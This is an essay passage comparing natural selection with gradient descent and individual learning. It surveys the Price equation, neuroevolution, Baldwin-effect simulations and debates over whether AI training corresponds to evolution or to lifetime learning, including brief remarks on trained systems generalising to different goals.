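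In Nakashima and Kobayashi's example of a first-order rule, an agent periodically shifts its probabilities towards the choices its own ancestors made. If an agent chooses types A and B equally often, and A leaves two offspring for every one that B leaves, about two-thirds of the ancestors in the surviving lines of descent will have been A. An agent that matches these proportions chooses A two-thirds of the time, and after another round its descendants choose it four-fifths of the time. The rule therefore follows a gradient without any agent measuring it. In the simulations, it reached the best strategy faster than random mutation did.

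Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result in population genetics, relates the speed of natural selection to the variance of fitness in the population. The two authors derive a counterpart in which the extra speed from learning depends on the variation in fitness among an agent's ancestors. The contributions of selection and learning can therefore go in the same direction but have different causes, which a researcher can measure separately.

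### Selection and belief

Selection also matches Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a statistician thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. If the coin lands heads, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of heads under it, then divides by the average chance, 0.5. This multiplies the three probabilities by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

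These are the relative fitnesses of the tits, and the results match as well. The three hypotheses end up with probabilities of 0.267, 0.333 and 0.4, which are also the shares of the three bill types among the young. If $q_i$ is the old share of a type or the old probability of a hypothesis, and $q_i'$ is the new one, then in both cases

$$q_i' = w_i q_i$$

Frank treats this as an identity and describes natural selection as an implicit process of inference, in which a population comes to reflect hidden facts about its environment. That seems fair for bills that fit the local food, but there is no true bill length for the tits to find. They become concentrated in whichever type leaves the most young. The coin does have an actual chance of landing heads, and further tosses will lead the statistician towards it if it is one of the three she considered. A small flock may also lose its best type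 in one bad winter, whereas Bayes's rule never eliminates a hypothesis that could have produced the evidence.

The match doesn't extend automatically to gradient descent, which usually keeps one set of weights rather than a collection of alternatives with different probabilities. Frank can describe a single network with the same geometry only by assigning probabilities to sets of weights that the training run never contained. He acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary.

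### Mutation as a kind of gradient descent

So far the comparison has set selection among existing types beside the adjustment of one network. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closer connection. Neuroevolution means training a neural network by mutation and selection, without calculating any slopes. They studied its simplest form, which needs only one network:

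1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. If the error hasn't risen, keep the change.
3. If the error has risen by $\Delta L$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$, and otherwise undo it. The larger $\beta$ is, the fewer harmful changes survive.
4. Repeat.

A network with one weight is enough to see why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the error rises with slope $g$ as the weight increases, and each mutation moves the weight up or down by $s$ with equal chance. The network always keeps a downward move. It keeps an upward move, which raises the error by $gs$, with a probability of about $1 - \beta g s$ when that rise is small. The average movement is therefore

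$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}s(1 - \beta g s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta s^2 g$$

That is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta s^2/2$. The slope entered through the slightly higher rate at which harmful mutations were undone, without anyone calculating it. Whitelam and colleagues prove this for any number of weights and any network layout, with the variance of the mutations in place of $s^2$.

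In a single run, the weight wanders a lot around its average path. If the slope is 0.5, $\beta$ is 1 and each mutation has size 0.1, the weight moves 0.0025 per round on average, but each mutation the network keeps moves it forty times that far. Whitelam and colleagues therefore equate a single run with gradient descent plus random noise. Only the average over many separate runs from the same starting weights matches plain gradient descent.

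They checked this by training a small network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 evolved networks stayed close to the network trained by gradient descent, though the largest weights differed somewhat. They found a similar match using a deeper network with 7,489 parameters and 100 runs. In another test, which allowed some harmful mutations, individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

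The proven match is exact only as mutations shrink to zero, and approximate when they are small. With larger mutations the network may still learn, but along a different path, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any reasonable time. If the network keeps only changes that don't raise the error, it still moves downhill on average, but the length of each step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The proof does not cover methods in which networks in a population exchange information or mutations alter a network's layout, because those methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

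These conditions leave out most of biology. A mutation in a tit changes a gene, which affects the bird only through its development, and sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. The result also depends on averaging over many histories, while each living species descends from only one. Even so, it shows that blind trial and error can follow a slope if the steps are small enough, which refutes one common argument for distinguishing natural selection from gradient descent.

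Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, make a much broader claim based on a looser definition. They describe deep learning as "two nested evolutionary algorithms". In the outer one, engineers try out settings such as the learning rate and keep those that work. In the inner one, gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights to a better position. Nielson and Elton link this to Campbell's nested hierarchy.

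The outer loop fits the description well because engineers compare variants and discard some. The inner loop fits only because Nielson and Elton call any process evolutionary if it produces candidate solutions and keeps the better ones over time. Their definition doesn't require copying, inheritance or random candidates, so it also includes a route-finding program. A gradient step usually works out a direction first, then produces one candidate in that direction and moves to it without testing any others.

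Nielson and Elton also give counterexamples, including fitting a straight line to data by solving for the answer directly, and the naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that sorts items by updating probabilities. So they place a form of Bayesian updating outside evolution, while Frank treats Bayesian updating and natural selection as the same calculation. "Deep learning is evolutionary" also means something different in each account, because Nielson and Elton include gradient descent on the grounds that it searches, while Frank includes it because its steps have the right algebraic form.

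### Evolution as multilevel learning

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021) make the most ambitious case for unity in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*. They use the mathematics of neural networks to try to build a theory of life's whole history, including its origin. They argue that evolution and learning match in too much detail for the likeness to be a mere analogy, and they attribute it to a "deep unity" among all the processes by which things in the universe evolve.

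In their model, an animal's surroundings and bodily state change fastest over one lifetime, its adjustable traits change more slowly, and its genes hardly change at all. Over thousands of generations, the genes become adjustable too. The team proposes that the same equations govern learning on every timescale, with different values for quantities such as the learning rate. Slow variables act as long-term memory for the fast ones, which can respond to events too brief for the genes to adapt to.

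Vanchurin and colleagues also give a reason for insulating genes from everyday experience: slow variables, such as genes, set the rules an organism operates by, and it would do badly if it changed those rules after every result.

The first of the theory's seven principles is that every evolving system has a loss function, a measure of error that falls as the system evolves. The others concern differences in timescale, gaps between levels, the possibility of summarising fast changes statistically, the recruitment of new variables, copying, and the flow of information between levels. The team then treats higher fitness as lower loss, using the formula $H = -T\log\varphi$, where $H$ is the loss, $\varphi$ is fitness and $T$ is a constant that acts as a temperature. In the neural-network version, the adjustable variables change by gradient descent.

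Vanchurin and colleagues assume gradient descent from the start rather than deriving it from the facts of biology. They also assume that survival amounts to solving an optimisation problem. They defend this as a useful way to set up the mathematics, and many theories begin with similar simplifications. But because the model assumes gradient descent, its agreement with gradient descent can't count as evidence that evolution works that way.

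The alarm calls also make it hard to say which loss function an evolving system has, because selection favours silence within a flock but calling between flocks. Vanchurin and colleagues call such conflicts "frustration" and regard them as a main source of biological complexity. Each level may then have its own loss function, and a biologist still has to find out what each one is and which has more influence. Vanchurin and colleagues describe their work as only an outline, with directly testable implications still to be worked out.

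### What a shared equation allows

Money in a savings account and bacteria in a dish can grow by the same equation. Anyone who knows the growth rate can use it to work out when either will double, without knowing anything about banking or biology. But we can't use it to predict whether a bank will fail or a drug will kill the bacteria.

With the Price equation, we can likewise use the slope and the variance to calculate how far selection moves the mean in one step. A result about gradient descent that depends only on a slope and a multiplier should also hold for selection, as long as the multiplier behaves in the same way. Results that depend on a fixed learning rate don't carry over, because selection changes the variance.

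The equation also doesn't identify what is being optimised. The covariance is 0.133 whether the longer-billed tits leave more young because they get more cream or because mates prefer them. The equation has a term for differences between parents and offspring, but only observation can show whether learned skills are inherited. They are inherited when engineers copy trained weights, but not when a tit lays an egg.

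The mathematics does not determine what an evolved or trained system will pursue. Suppose some tits open milk bottles because they like cream and others because they are drawn to shiny foil. As long as every bottle has a foil top, both sorts of bird open the same bottles and leave the same number of young. Selection therefore favours neither, and the Price equation gives the same result whichever is more common. If the dairy switches to cardboard tops, only the birds that like cream have a reason to keep coming. Two networks can likewise have the same error on all their training data and behave differently on new inputs.

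Some researchers think the unity goes deeper. Frank points out that selection and many learning algorithms not only move in the same direction but also make the largest gain available for a given amount of movement. He sees them as different implementations of one underlying process and thinks methods from one field could improve the other. Whitelam and colleagues could add that, where their proof applies, the averaged evolved network and the trained one are the same, so they will also do the same thing with unfamiliar input. Vanchurin and colleagues see the likeness in a whole pattern of levels and timescales, which a resemblance between two formulas would not explain.

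Frank's point about gains is correct, but selection and plain gradient descent measure the size of a move differently. For selection, a move counts as smaller in directions where the population already varies, while plain gradient descent measures distance the same way in every direction. Each process makes the most improvement for a move of a given size by its own measure, so the two can start from the same place, face the same slopes and still move in different directions, as they did with the tits' toes.

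The argument from identical networks is stronger, because its conclusion extends to behaviour. But it requires evolution and gradient descent to use the same network, starting weights and measure of error, with tiny mutations and results averaged over many runs. A comparison between the evolution of humans and the training of a language model meets none of these conditions.

The pattern of timescales is real, and it may well help to explain why both brains and AI systems have fast learning inside slow learning. But Vanchurin and colleagues find the same pattern in atoms, planetary systems and clusters of galaxies, so it is too general for us to infer from it whether an AI will pursue the goal it was trained on. Even when two systems are more closely alike, they may have come about in different ways. Iizuka (2026), in *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis*, speculates that living things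 copy themselves by compressing and rebuilding genetic information in layers, much as some neural networks do with images, but says that the way evolution acquires those layers "differs fundamentally" from the training of a network.

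## What happens in simulations that combine evolution with individual learning?

Since the 1980s, researchers have built simulations in which a population evolves while its members learn. They can switch off either process and see what changes, which isn't possible with a real flock of tits. The results show how misleading it can be to treat the two processes as one.

### Twenty connections

Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) simulates a problem that is almost impossible for selection alone to solve. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if exactly the right ones are present. There are about a million possible patterns ($2^{20}$), and a network with 19 connections right is no more useful than one with none right.

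One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms. A 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a question mark leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism learns by random search. On every trial it sets all its switches at random, and if it finds the right pattern, it keeps it. Each generation has 1,000 organisms. According to *GAs in Scientific Models*, a set of lecture notes from Montana State University, half the genes start as question marks and the rest are split evenly between 1 and 0. Each organism gets 1,000 trials, and the population evolves for 50 generations without mutation.

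An organism with even one wrong fixed gene can never find the pattern. Only about three of the first thousand organisms will have no wrong gene, since the chance is $0.75^{20}$. These few may succeed, and the sooner they do, the more likely they are to become parents. An organism's chance of being chosen is proportional to

$$1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials it has left when it finds the pattern. An organism that never finds it scores 1. One with ten correct genes and ten question marks has 1,024 settings to search and scores about 7.9 on average. With five question marks the average is about 19.4, and with none the score is 20.

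So half the right genes give an organism a large advantage, although half the right network is useless on its own. The organism's offspring inherit its question marks, not the settings it found. Correct fixed genes spread anyway, because organisms with more of them finish learning sooner. This is the Baldwin effect, named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that organisms discover the trait by learning but acquire it through ordinary selection, because learning makes an otherwise useless partial set of genes valuable.

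The scores also explain why correct genes never completely replace the question marks. Replacing the last five raises the score by only about 3%, so Hinton and Nowlan saw very little selection for it. Without learning, their population never solved the problem. Even if an organism had been born with the right network, mating with a different organism would probably have broken up the pattern in its offspring.

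Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make 50,000 in total, far fewer than the million possible patterns. But those organisms could make up to 50 million learning trials between them, so the method saved on organisms rather than guesses. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial can be almost as helpful to the search as a whole new organism, and uses far fewer resources.

In these simulations, learning affects how the genes evolve, even though offspring don't inherit the settings their parents learned. Someone who merged the two levels could wrongly predict that offspring would inherit those settings, or that learning couldn't affect the genes without such inheritance.

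How much this matters in nature depends on how hard the evolutionary problem is without learning. Hinton and Nowlan admit that their example is extreme. If each correct connection brought a small benefit, selection could accumulate them without learning. They say that biologists who think nature is mostly like that will find the Baldwin effect of little interest. Learning can also hide genetic differences. If each organism had a million trials, and the scores were scaled to match, having ten question marks would be almost as good as having none. In the simulations in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolution was faster with an intermediate amount of learning than with none or too much.

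### When evolution supplies the goals

Hinton and Nowlan assumed that an organism could recognise the right pattern when it found it. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let that ability evolve as well. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, and carnivores and walls to avoid. Each agent has two small networks, with 84 weights in total. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns the same information into a number that represents how good the situation is.

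Genes set the starting weights of both the action network and the evaluation network, but only the action network learns. If the evaluation network's score rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar circumstances, and less likely if the score falls. The evaluation network stays fixed for life, so it works as a set of inborn goals. The agents get no external signal that plants are good, so a lineage whose evaluation network gives plants a low score will tend to learn to avoid food and starve.

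Ackley and Littman compared populations that evolved and learned, only learned, only evolved, had fixed random weights, or moved at random. Those that both evolved and learned did best. Learning alone beat evolution alone, and the Montana State notes take this to mean that it is easier to specify what is good than what to do.

Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit. At first its agents had to learn to approach plants, guided by the evaluation network. Over the generations, approaching plants became innate, as the Baldwin effect predicts. The evaluation network then mattered less, since an agent that approaches food from birth will eat whether or not it also rates food highly. Mutations that spoiled the network now did their carriers little harm, so selection no longer removed them. Ackley and Littman call this shielding, because good innate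 behaviour shields bad learning signals from selection. The population eventually died out, partly because of shielding.

The signals that had first trained these agents to approach plants decayed, but the agents kept approaching plants. An observer who watched only their behaviour could therefore easily have missed the change in their goals. This is a case study of a single population, so it can't show how often such decay happens.

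The original report of the experiment omitted the learning rates and any statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world on a 100-by-100 grid and ran each version 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run. They also tested agents that used short lists of adjustable if-then rules in place of the action and evaluation networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the last agent died.

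| What could change | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 1,277.1 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 1,149.1 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 1,013.0 |
| Nothing (fixed random weights) | 905.4 | not run |

Agents that moved at random lasted 863.8 steps, longer than neural agents with evolution alone. Perhaps 2,000 steps allowed too few generations for selection to have much effect. The ranking of the first three rows agrees with Ackley and Littman's, but the strange behaviour of the evaluation network appeared in runs of more than three million steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave shielding to future work.

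The choice of reward can also cause learning to reduce reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could choose whether to mate, and rewarded them for gaining energy. The agents learned to lose interest in mating. Learning had worked as designed, but the reward left out mating, which the population needed. When the researchers added a reward that made mating always pleasant, the problem went away, and learning kept alive populations of imperfect agents that would have gone extinct with evolution alone.

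Marriott and Chebib (2014) simulated a colony of agents that could evolve, learn alone and learn from one another. They found that selection for learning sometimes suppressed selection for reproduction. Unlike individual learning, learning from others could also support a second evolutionary process decoupled from the genetic one.

### Three loops

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, added a third loop, aiming to evolve a network that could learn a task none of its ancestors had encountered. The network has 70 artificial neurons. It receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. There are 16 possible rules for determining the answer from the signals, such as "answer 1 if the two signals match".

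The innermost of the three nested loops is a single trial, which lasts one simulated second. During it, the network has to hold the first signal in its activity until the second arrives. The middle loop is a lifetime of 400 trials under the same rule. After each answer, an error signal changes the strength of the connections (plasticity), which lets the network work out the rule. The outermost loop is evolution, which runs for 1,000 generations of 500 networks and adjusts the inborn strength and plasticity of every connection. Networks do not pass on what they learned during their lives. Each network is scored on its errors in the last 100 trials of its life, so it isn't penalised for doing badly at first.

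This outermost loop differs from natural selection in that the program combines the scores of all the mutated copies into an estimate of the gradient, then moves one parent genome along it. A step of gradient descent can therefore play the role of evolution here, and you can't tell which biological process a loop resembles just because it is called "outer". Miconi points out that the outer loop of an ordinary learning-to-learn experiment corresponds to the middle loop of this one.

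Miconi excluded the matching rule and its opposite from the evolutionary training, leaving 14 rules. Networks in the first generation learned little in their lifetimes. After 1,000 generations, the evolved networks could learn the matching rule by trial and error, although none of their ancestors had encountered it.

Miconi then removed the loops one at a time. Without plasticity, the networks failed on the rules they had evolved with and on an easier unseen rule, and a larger network of 150 neurons failed too. Without evolution, a single network that went through 1,000 tasks in a row still performed at chance on the matching rule.

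Miconi hypothesizes that the system without plasticity failed because the experiment required three levels of learning and the system had only two. A network with fixed connections has to use its activity both to remember the current signal and to work out the rule over many trials. But plasticity also provides thousands of extra places to store information, so the system without it could have failed because it had too little memory. To check, Miconi allowed plasticity only in the connections among ten neurons. The network still learned, though less smoothly, which makes a simple lack of memory a less likely explanation.

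Miconi's result suggests that miscounting the levels can ruin a particular design. It is weaker evidence that a certain number of levels is always necessary, and it doesn't establish that every level of learning needs its own mechanism. Large language models can often work out a rule and apply it by in-context learning alone, so a large enough network can apparently do in one loop what Miconi's small networks needed two loops to do. Even Miconi's model leaves out a loop that animals have, in which what they learn from one task helps them with the next.

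### Inheriting or discarding what was learned

In all three designs, parents don't pass on what they learn to their offspring. Hinton and Nowlan explain why inheriting learned traits would be hard for an animal. Its genes affect its brain only through a long process of development, so putting a learned skill into the genes would require working out which genetic changes would produce that skill. Engineers can avoid this problem when the "genes" are a network's starting weights, because a program can copy the trained weights into the offspring.

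Whether organisms inherit what their parents learned affects what evolves. Suppose that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could pass on their learned switch settings as fixed genes. Once one organism found the right pattern, every gene it passed to its offspring would be fixed at the correct setting, and the question marks, which leave connections open to learning, would soon disappear from the population. If a different pattern then became the useful one, organisms with no switches left could not learn it. The original population keeps some of its question marks, so it might be able to learn the new pattern if the changes fell on those connections.

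Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested the discarding method on modern networks. In each generation, they trained every network by gradient descent and then scored it. They made the next generation by adding small random changes to the weights the best networks had before training. They contrast this with earlier methods that passed on learned weights, among which they wrongly include Hinton and Nowlan's. Their procedure is an example of what Frank calls non-heritable learning.

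One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both reached 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, however, the network at birth balanced the pole for an average of 5.28 steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.88. In the second task, a network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. The combined method again produced no improvement at birth, even after 4,000 generations.

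But those 4,000 generations had made the network much faster at learning the facts. A network with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach over 99% accuracy, and the evolved network needed 148. Testing the evolved network only at birth would have shown no benefit from evolution. The order of learning also changed. Ordinary networks separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, whereas during evolution these networks came to distinguish all the levels at once.

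If the population stayed at its starting size of 100, with 100 passes for each network in each generation, evolution used 40 million passes to save each new network about 1,450. The total saved would match the passes evolution used only after some 28,000 new networks had started from the evolved weights. Every repeat took 148 passes, which suggests that the repeats started from the same evolved network. If so, the comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary if evolution were run again.

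Model-agnostic meta-learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for starting weights from which a network can learn quickly. It uses gradient descent in both loops. In a typical test, the network has to tell apart five kinds of object, and the inner loop trains on only one or a few labelled pictures of each. For a while, many researchers thought the method worked because the network became good at learning, as the method's name suggests.

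Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019. They switched off the inner loop for every layer except the last, which assigns the labels, and accuracy hardly changed. After training, they removed the last layer too and classified each new picture by comparing the network's internal response to it with the responses to the labelled pictures. Accuracy was again about the same. The outer loop had already found features that worked for most of these tasks, so the inner loop had little left to learn. Pope uses this result in his argument about the sharp left turn.

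The network still needed the labelled pictures for comparison, so some adaptation remained even without any change in the weights. The tasks were also quite similar, and the inner loop may matter more on tasks with less in common.

Midler and Pan Vazquez's method and model-agnostic meta-learning both score a network after it has learned and then discard the learned weights. Midler and Pan Vazquez's outer loop produced a network that was useless before training but learned quickly, while the outer loop of model-agnostic meta-learning produced one that barely needed training. The nested structure therefore doesn't show which loop supplies the network's knowledge. To find out, researchers have to switch one loop off, as Raghu and colleagues did.

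### From small networks to large models

The simulated organisms in this section had 20 connections, 84 weights or 70 neurons, and Midler and Pan Vazquez ran all of their simulations on a laptop. Large language models have billions of weights or more. This difference in size doesn't matter for some questions, because one counterexample of any size is enough to refute the claim that learning can't influence evolution unless it is inherited, or the claim that a population which behaves well must have sound goals.

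The numbers are much less likely to carry over to other systems. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's simulated world, adding evolution to neural agents that could already learn added 61 steps of survival, but replacing their networks with rule lists added 202. If the choice of representation matters more than the presence of a whole optimisation loop, we can't expect the size of an effect in one small world to hold in a language model. The tenfold gain in learning speed comes from a single small task, and nobody knows whether it would grow or vanish at a larger scale.

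A model's training may also lack the structure that produced the Baldwin effect, which depends on judging learners after they have learned and then discarding what they learned. When a developer continues training from a model's existing weights, the earlier learning carries over and doesn't need to be rediscovered. Training is closer to Hinton and Nowlan's simulation when engineers try several training recipes, delete the resulting networks and keep the best recipe, because the choice of recipe depends on learning that the next network won't inherit.

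One great advantage of small simulations is that researchers can repeat them. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo could run every version of their world 4,000 times. A laboratory can rarely afford to train a very large model twice from scratch, so it may be unable to tell which of the model's traits would come back in a second run and which were accidents of the first.

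## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution, and which to learning in a lifetime?

In a simulation, the programmer decides which loop represents evolution. Nobody made that decision for language model training, and writers on AI have proposed at least five ways to match its parts to evolution and lifetime learning.

Suppose a user gives a language model a page of rules for an invented card game, and the model plays it reasonably well. One could compare the model's training to the evolution of a human player's brain, and its reading of the rules to the player's learning. One could instead compare the training to the player's childhood and schooling, in which case the engineers who wrote the training code correspond to evolution.

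### Gradient descent as evolution

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes the most direct case that gradient descent corresponds to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar comparison when they call evolution a base optimizer and the brain its product.

Buckman thinks training a network should be compared with evolution, not with human learning. Pre-training uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but adding one by gradient descent takes a large dataset and can ruin a skill the network already had. Some researchers take these differences as a sign that neural networks will never reach human-level intelligence. But evolution was also slow, drew on the experience of a vast number of ancestors, and could lose old abilities. Buckman's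 comparison for human learning is what the model does once trained, when it can learn a card game from a single page, much as a person would.

Buckman also points out that large language models have more weights than human DNA has room for, which counts against his matching. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so each holds two bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, almost 190 times as much. The model can also write an essay in its first conversation, while a newborn can't speak. Training therefore seems to supply a lot that people have to learn for themselves. One of Buckman's readers replied that the number of weights is misleading, because the part of the network that produces its abilities is probably much smaller.

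### The genome as training code

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) moves each part of the analogy up by one level. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Byrnes uses the example of a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. He compares the human genome to the code for training and running the program, a human lifetime of learning to the training, and a thinking adult to the trained program. Evolution has no counterpart in this example because engineers wrote the code, which Byrnes calls "intelligent design, not evolution".

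The genome's small size supports this matching and is a problem for Buckman's view. Byrnes says that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections between its cells, so the genome can't specify them one by one. He concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives, though he concedes that nobody knows how to convert a number of connections into an amount of stored knowledge. Training code, like the genome, is small, and it contains almost no facts about the world.

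Byrnes defines the analogy he rejects quite narrowly. It has three ingredients:

1. People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm, the trained model.
2. The outer algorithm is the lead designer. It works out what the inner algorithm is and how it operates, while its human users may not even know that the result contains, say, a planning system. A search that only sets the learning rate or the number of layers in a human design doesn't count.
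3. The inner algorithm is the AGI and can think without the outer one. A person who hears a hard question doesn't have children and wait for their descendants to evolve an answer.

Byrnes is happy to accept any two of the three, but he doesn't expect AGI to arrive with all of them. He thinks the third will quite likely be missing, because he expects an AGI to keep changing its own weights as it works. He describes a system that spends ten minutes on a question and needs, in the last five, what it learned in the first five. He says people think this way, with no sharp line between learning and using what they have learned.

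Byrnes argues that engineers, rather than an automated search, should design the learning algorithm. He thinks automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs fits this description, since it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture details like the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm, however, may need weeks on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few simple principles that people can understand. He also notes that engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding thousands of random machines.

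Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by search to run slowly. If it has to sort a list and the engineers didn't anticipate this, it must use whatever operations the network has, mostly multiplying tables of numbers, instead of the fast sorting routine an engineer would have used. Byrnes thinks the slowdown could be many orders of magnitude. A reader who commented on the post expected much less than a factor of ten, because engineers can choose a network whose operations suit the hardware and let training make good use of them.

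### How much a slow loop can learn

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that automated search had already found learning algorithms. Among other examples, the reader cited a 2021 project by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program uses its later predictions to correct its earlier ones. The reader also cited Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which argues that AI researchers should put much more effort into algorithms that generate AI, because Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced general intelligence on Earth.

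Byrnes replied that slow outer loops yield few bits of information. Suppose an outer loop tests 16 learning algorithms at a time and keeps the best. Each choice supplies four bits, since $\log_2 16 = 4$. If each algorithm must train for a month before it can be judged, five years of testing supply 240 bits, which might determine a few dozen settings but could not specify a complicated algorithm. Natural selection also gained little information from each generation, but it ran for billions of years.

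Byrnes saw the Co-Reyes project as a search for good settings within a human design. He calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, because it chose one formula for the error from fewer than $2^{104}$ possibilities. Humans wrote the rest of the system, probably thousands of lines of code. The researchers had also made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the possibilities, and they could explain why the formulas they found worked.

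That deals with the Co-Reyes example, but in-context learning is a harder case for him. Another reader pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it. Gradient descent found the procedure for doing this, and no engineer wrote it. The argument about few bits doesn't apply here, because pre-training corrects the weights at every stretch of text instead of producing a single score for a finished model.

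Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 learns from its input in a sense, but he doubted that a model could keep building new ideas on top of one another without changing its weights. A new bicycle mechanic, he wrote, learns thousands of connected facts about how a chain looks, moves and feels, and working memory is the wrong place to keep them. He also saw a problem with training a model for both knowledge and learning, because the more it knows at the start, the less training rewards it for learning. A model that already knows the contents of a biology textbook can pass the quiz without learning anything from the book. He called this probably the weakest part of his argument, and granted that the evolutionary analogy might be fine if he was wrong about it.

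Later models have weakened it further. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some models now accept a million. Pre-training evidently rewards learning from context as well as knowledge, perhaps because so much text contains names, arguments and stories that are new to the model. But what a model learns in context still doesn't last, whereas a mechanic remembers the chain the next morning.

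In another reply, a reader defended the first matching, arguing that training resembles evolution because it lays out the large-scale structure of the network, such as which layers handle vision, just as evolution laid out the regions of the brain. Byrnes guessed that specifying such a layout takes hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits, and that engineers could supply them with some help from automated search. The two therefore disagreed more about how much of the design would come from people than about what would happen.

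### The research field as evolution

Another reader wanted to put evolution back into Byrnes's table as a new top row. It would pair genomes evolving over millions of generations with code evolving across an industry over thousands of days, where better code wins out in the market, in academic prestige and in researchers' minds. On this view, evolution corresponds to the whole field of machine-learning research.

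Pope reasons similarly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), where he compares evolution to researchers' search for a network design. Both searches had a narrow aim and found a general learner. Evolution, he writes, gave humans a learning process and then biased it towards what their ancestors needed. Researchers looked for a network that would do well on language and found the transformer, the design behind most language models. With almost no changes, it could also learn to recognise images, process audio and find its way around games.

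The two searches work very differently, however. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in the 20 years of a human generation. Natural selection takes one step in that time, and everything the brain learned is lost at death, except what culture preserves. AI developers instead adjust the recipe on small models, then use most of their computing power on one large run. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did on the final training run.

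Unlike natural selection, an engineer can also see where the error began to rise in a failed training run, guess the reason and warn colleagues. Methods then spread through papers, shared code and conversation, so the field resembles the tits of Wytham, which learned to open boxes from one another, at least as much as it resembles selection among genes. Researchers' work could therefore be matched to cultural transmission just as well as to evolution.

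In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader suggested that newer models had brought back the two-level structure. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and during reinforcement learning the score may come only at the end, much as selection acts on the outcome of an animal's whole life. A second reader pointed out that gradient descent can use the contents of the chain when it changes the weights, whereas evolution can't write what an animal saw into its genes. This reader added that the model begins its next chain with everything it learned in pre-training, while each animal has to start again.

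### Positions in between

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) sorts research on intelligent machines into lifetime learning and evolution. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explained why he doubts that the stages of a language model's training fit either category.

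Models need trillions of tokens, though no human hears or reads trillions of words. Amodei's explanation was that a network begins as random weights, whereas a baby's brain begins with its regions already connected to one another and to the senses and muscles. Pre-training has to supply some of what evolution provided, as well as what a child learns. He therefore places pre-training and reinforcement learning between human evolution and on-the-spot human learning. In-context learning comes between long-term and short-term human learning, since a model with room for a million tokens in its context can adapt to far more than a person can hold in mind at once.

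Patel asked why, if models can learn on the fly, companies build training exercises to teach them particular programs such as Slack. Amodei replied that the aim is not to cover every skill. He recalled that an early language model, given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never seen that list. He expects reinforcement learning on many tasks to generalise in the same way. If it does, training gives models some ability to learn, as evolution did for people, as well as specific skills. The interview leaves open how much of each training provides.

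Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, had given Patel a different answer in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He is wary of comparing AI systems with animals, because developers don't run anything like the process that made animals. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which he attributes to evolution, not learning. Language models start by imitating what people have written on the internet, so he likens them to ghosts or spirits. But he also thinks that pre-training, like evolution, supplies a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", meaning the version that is practical with current technology.

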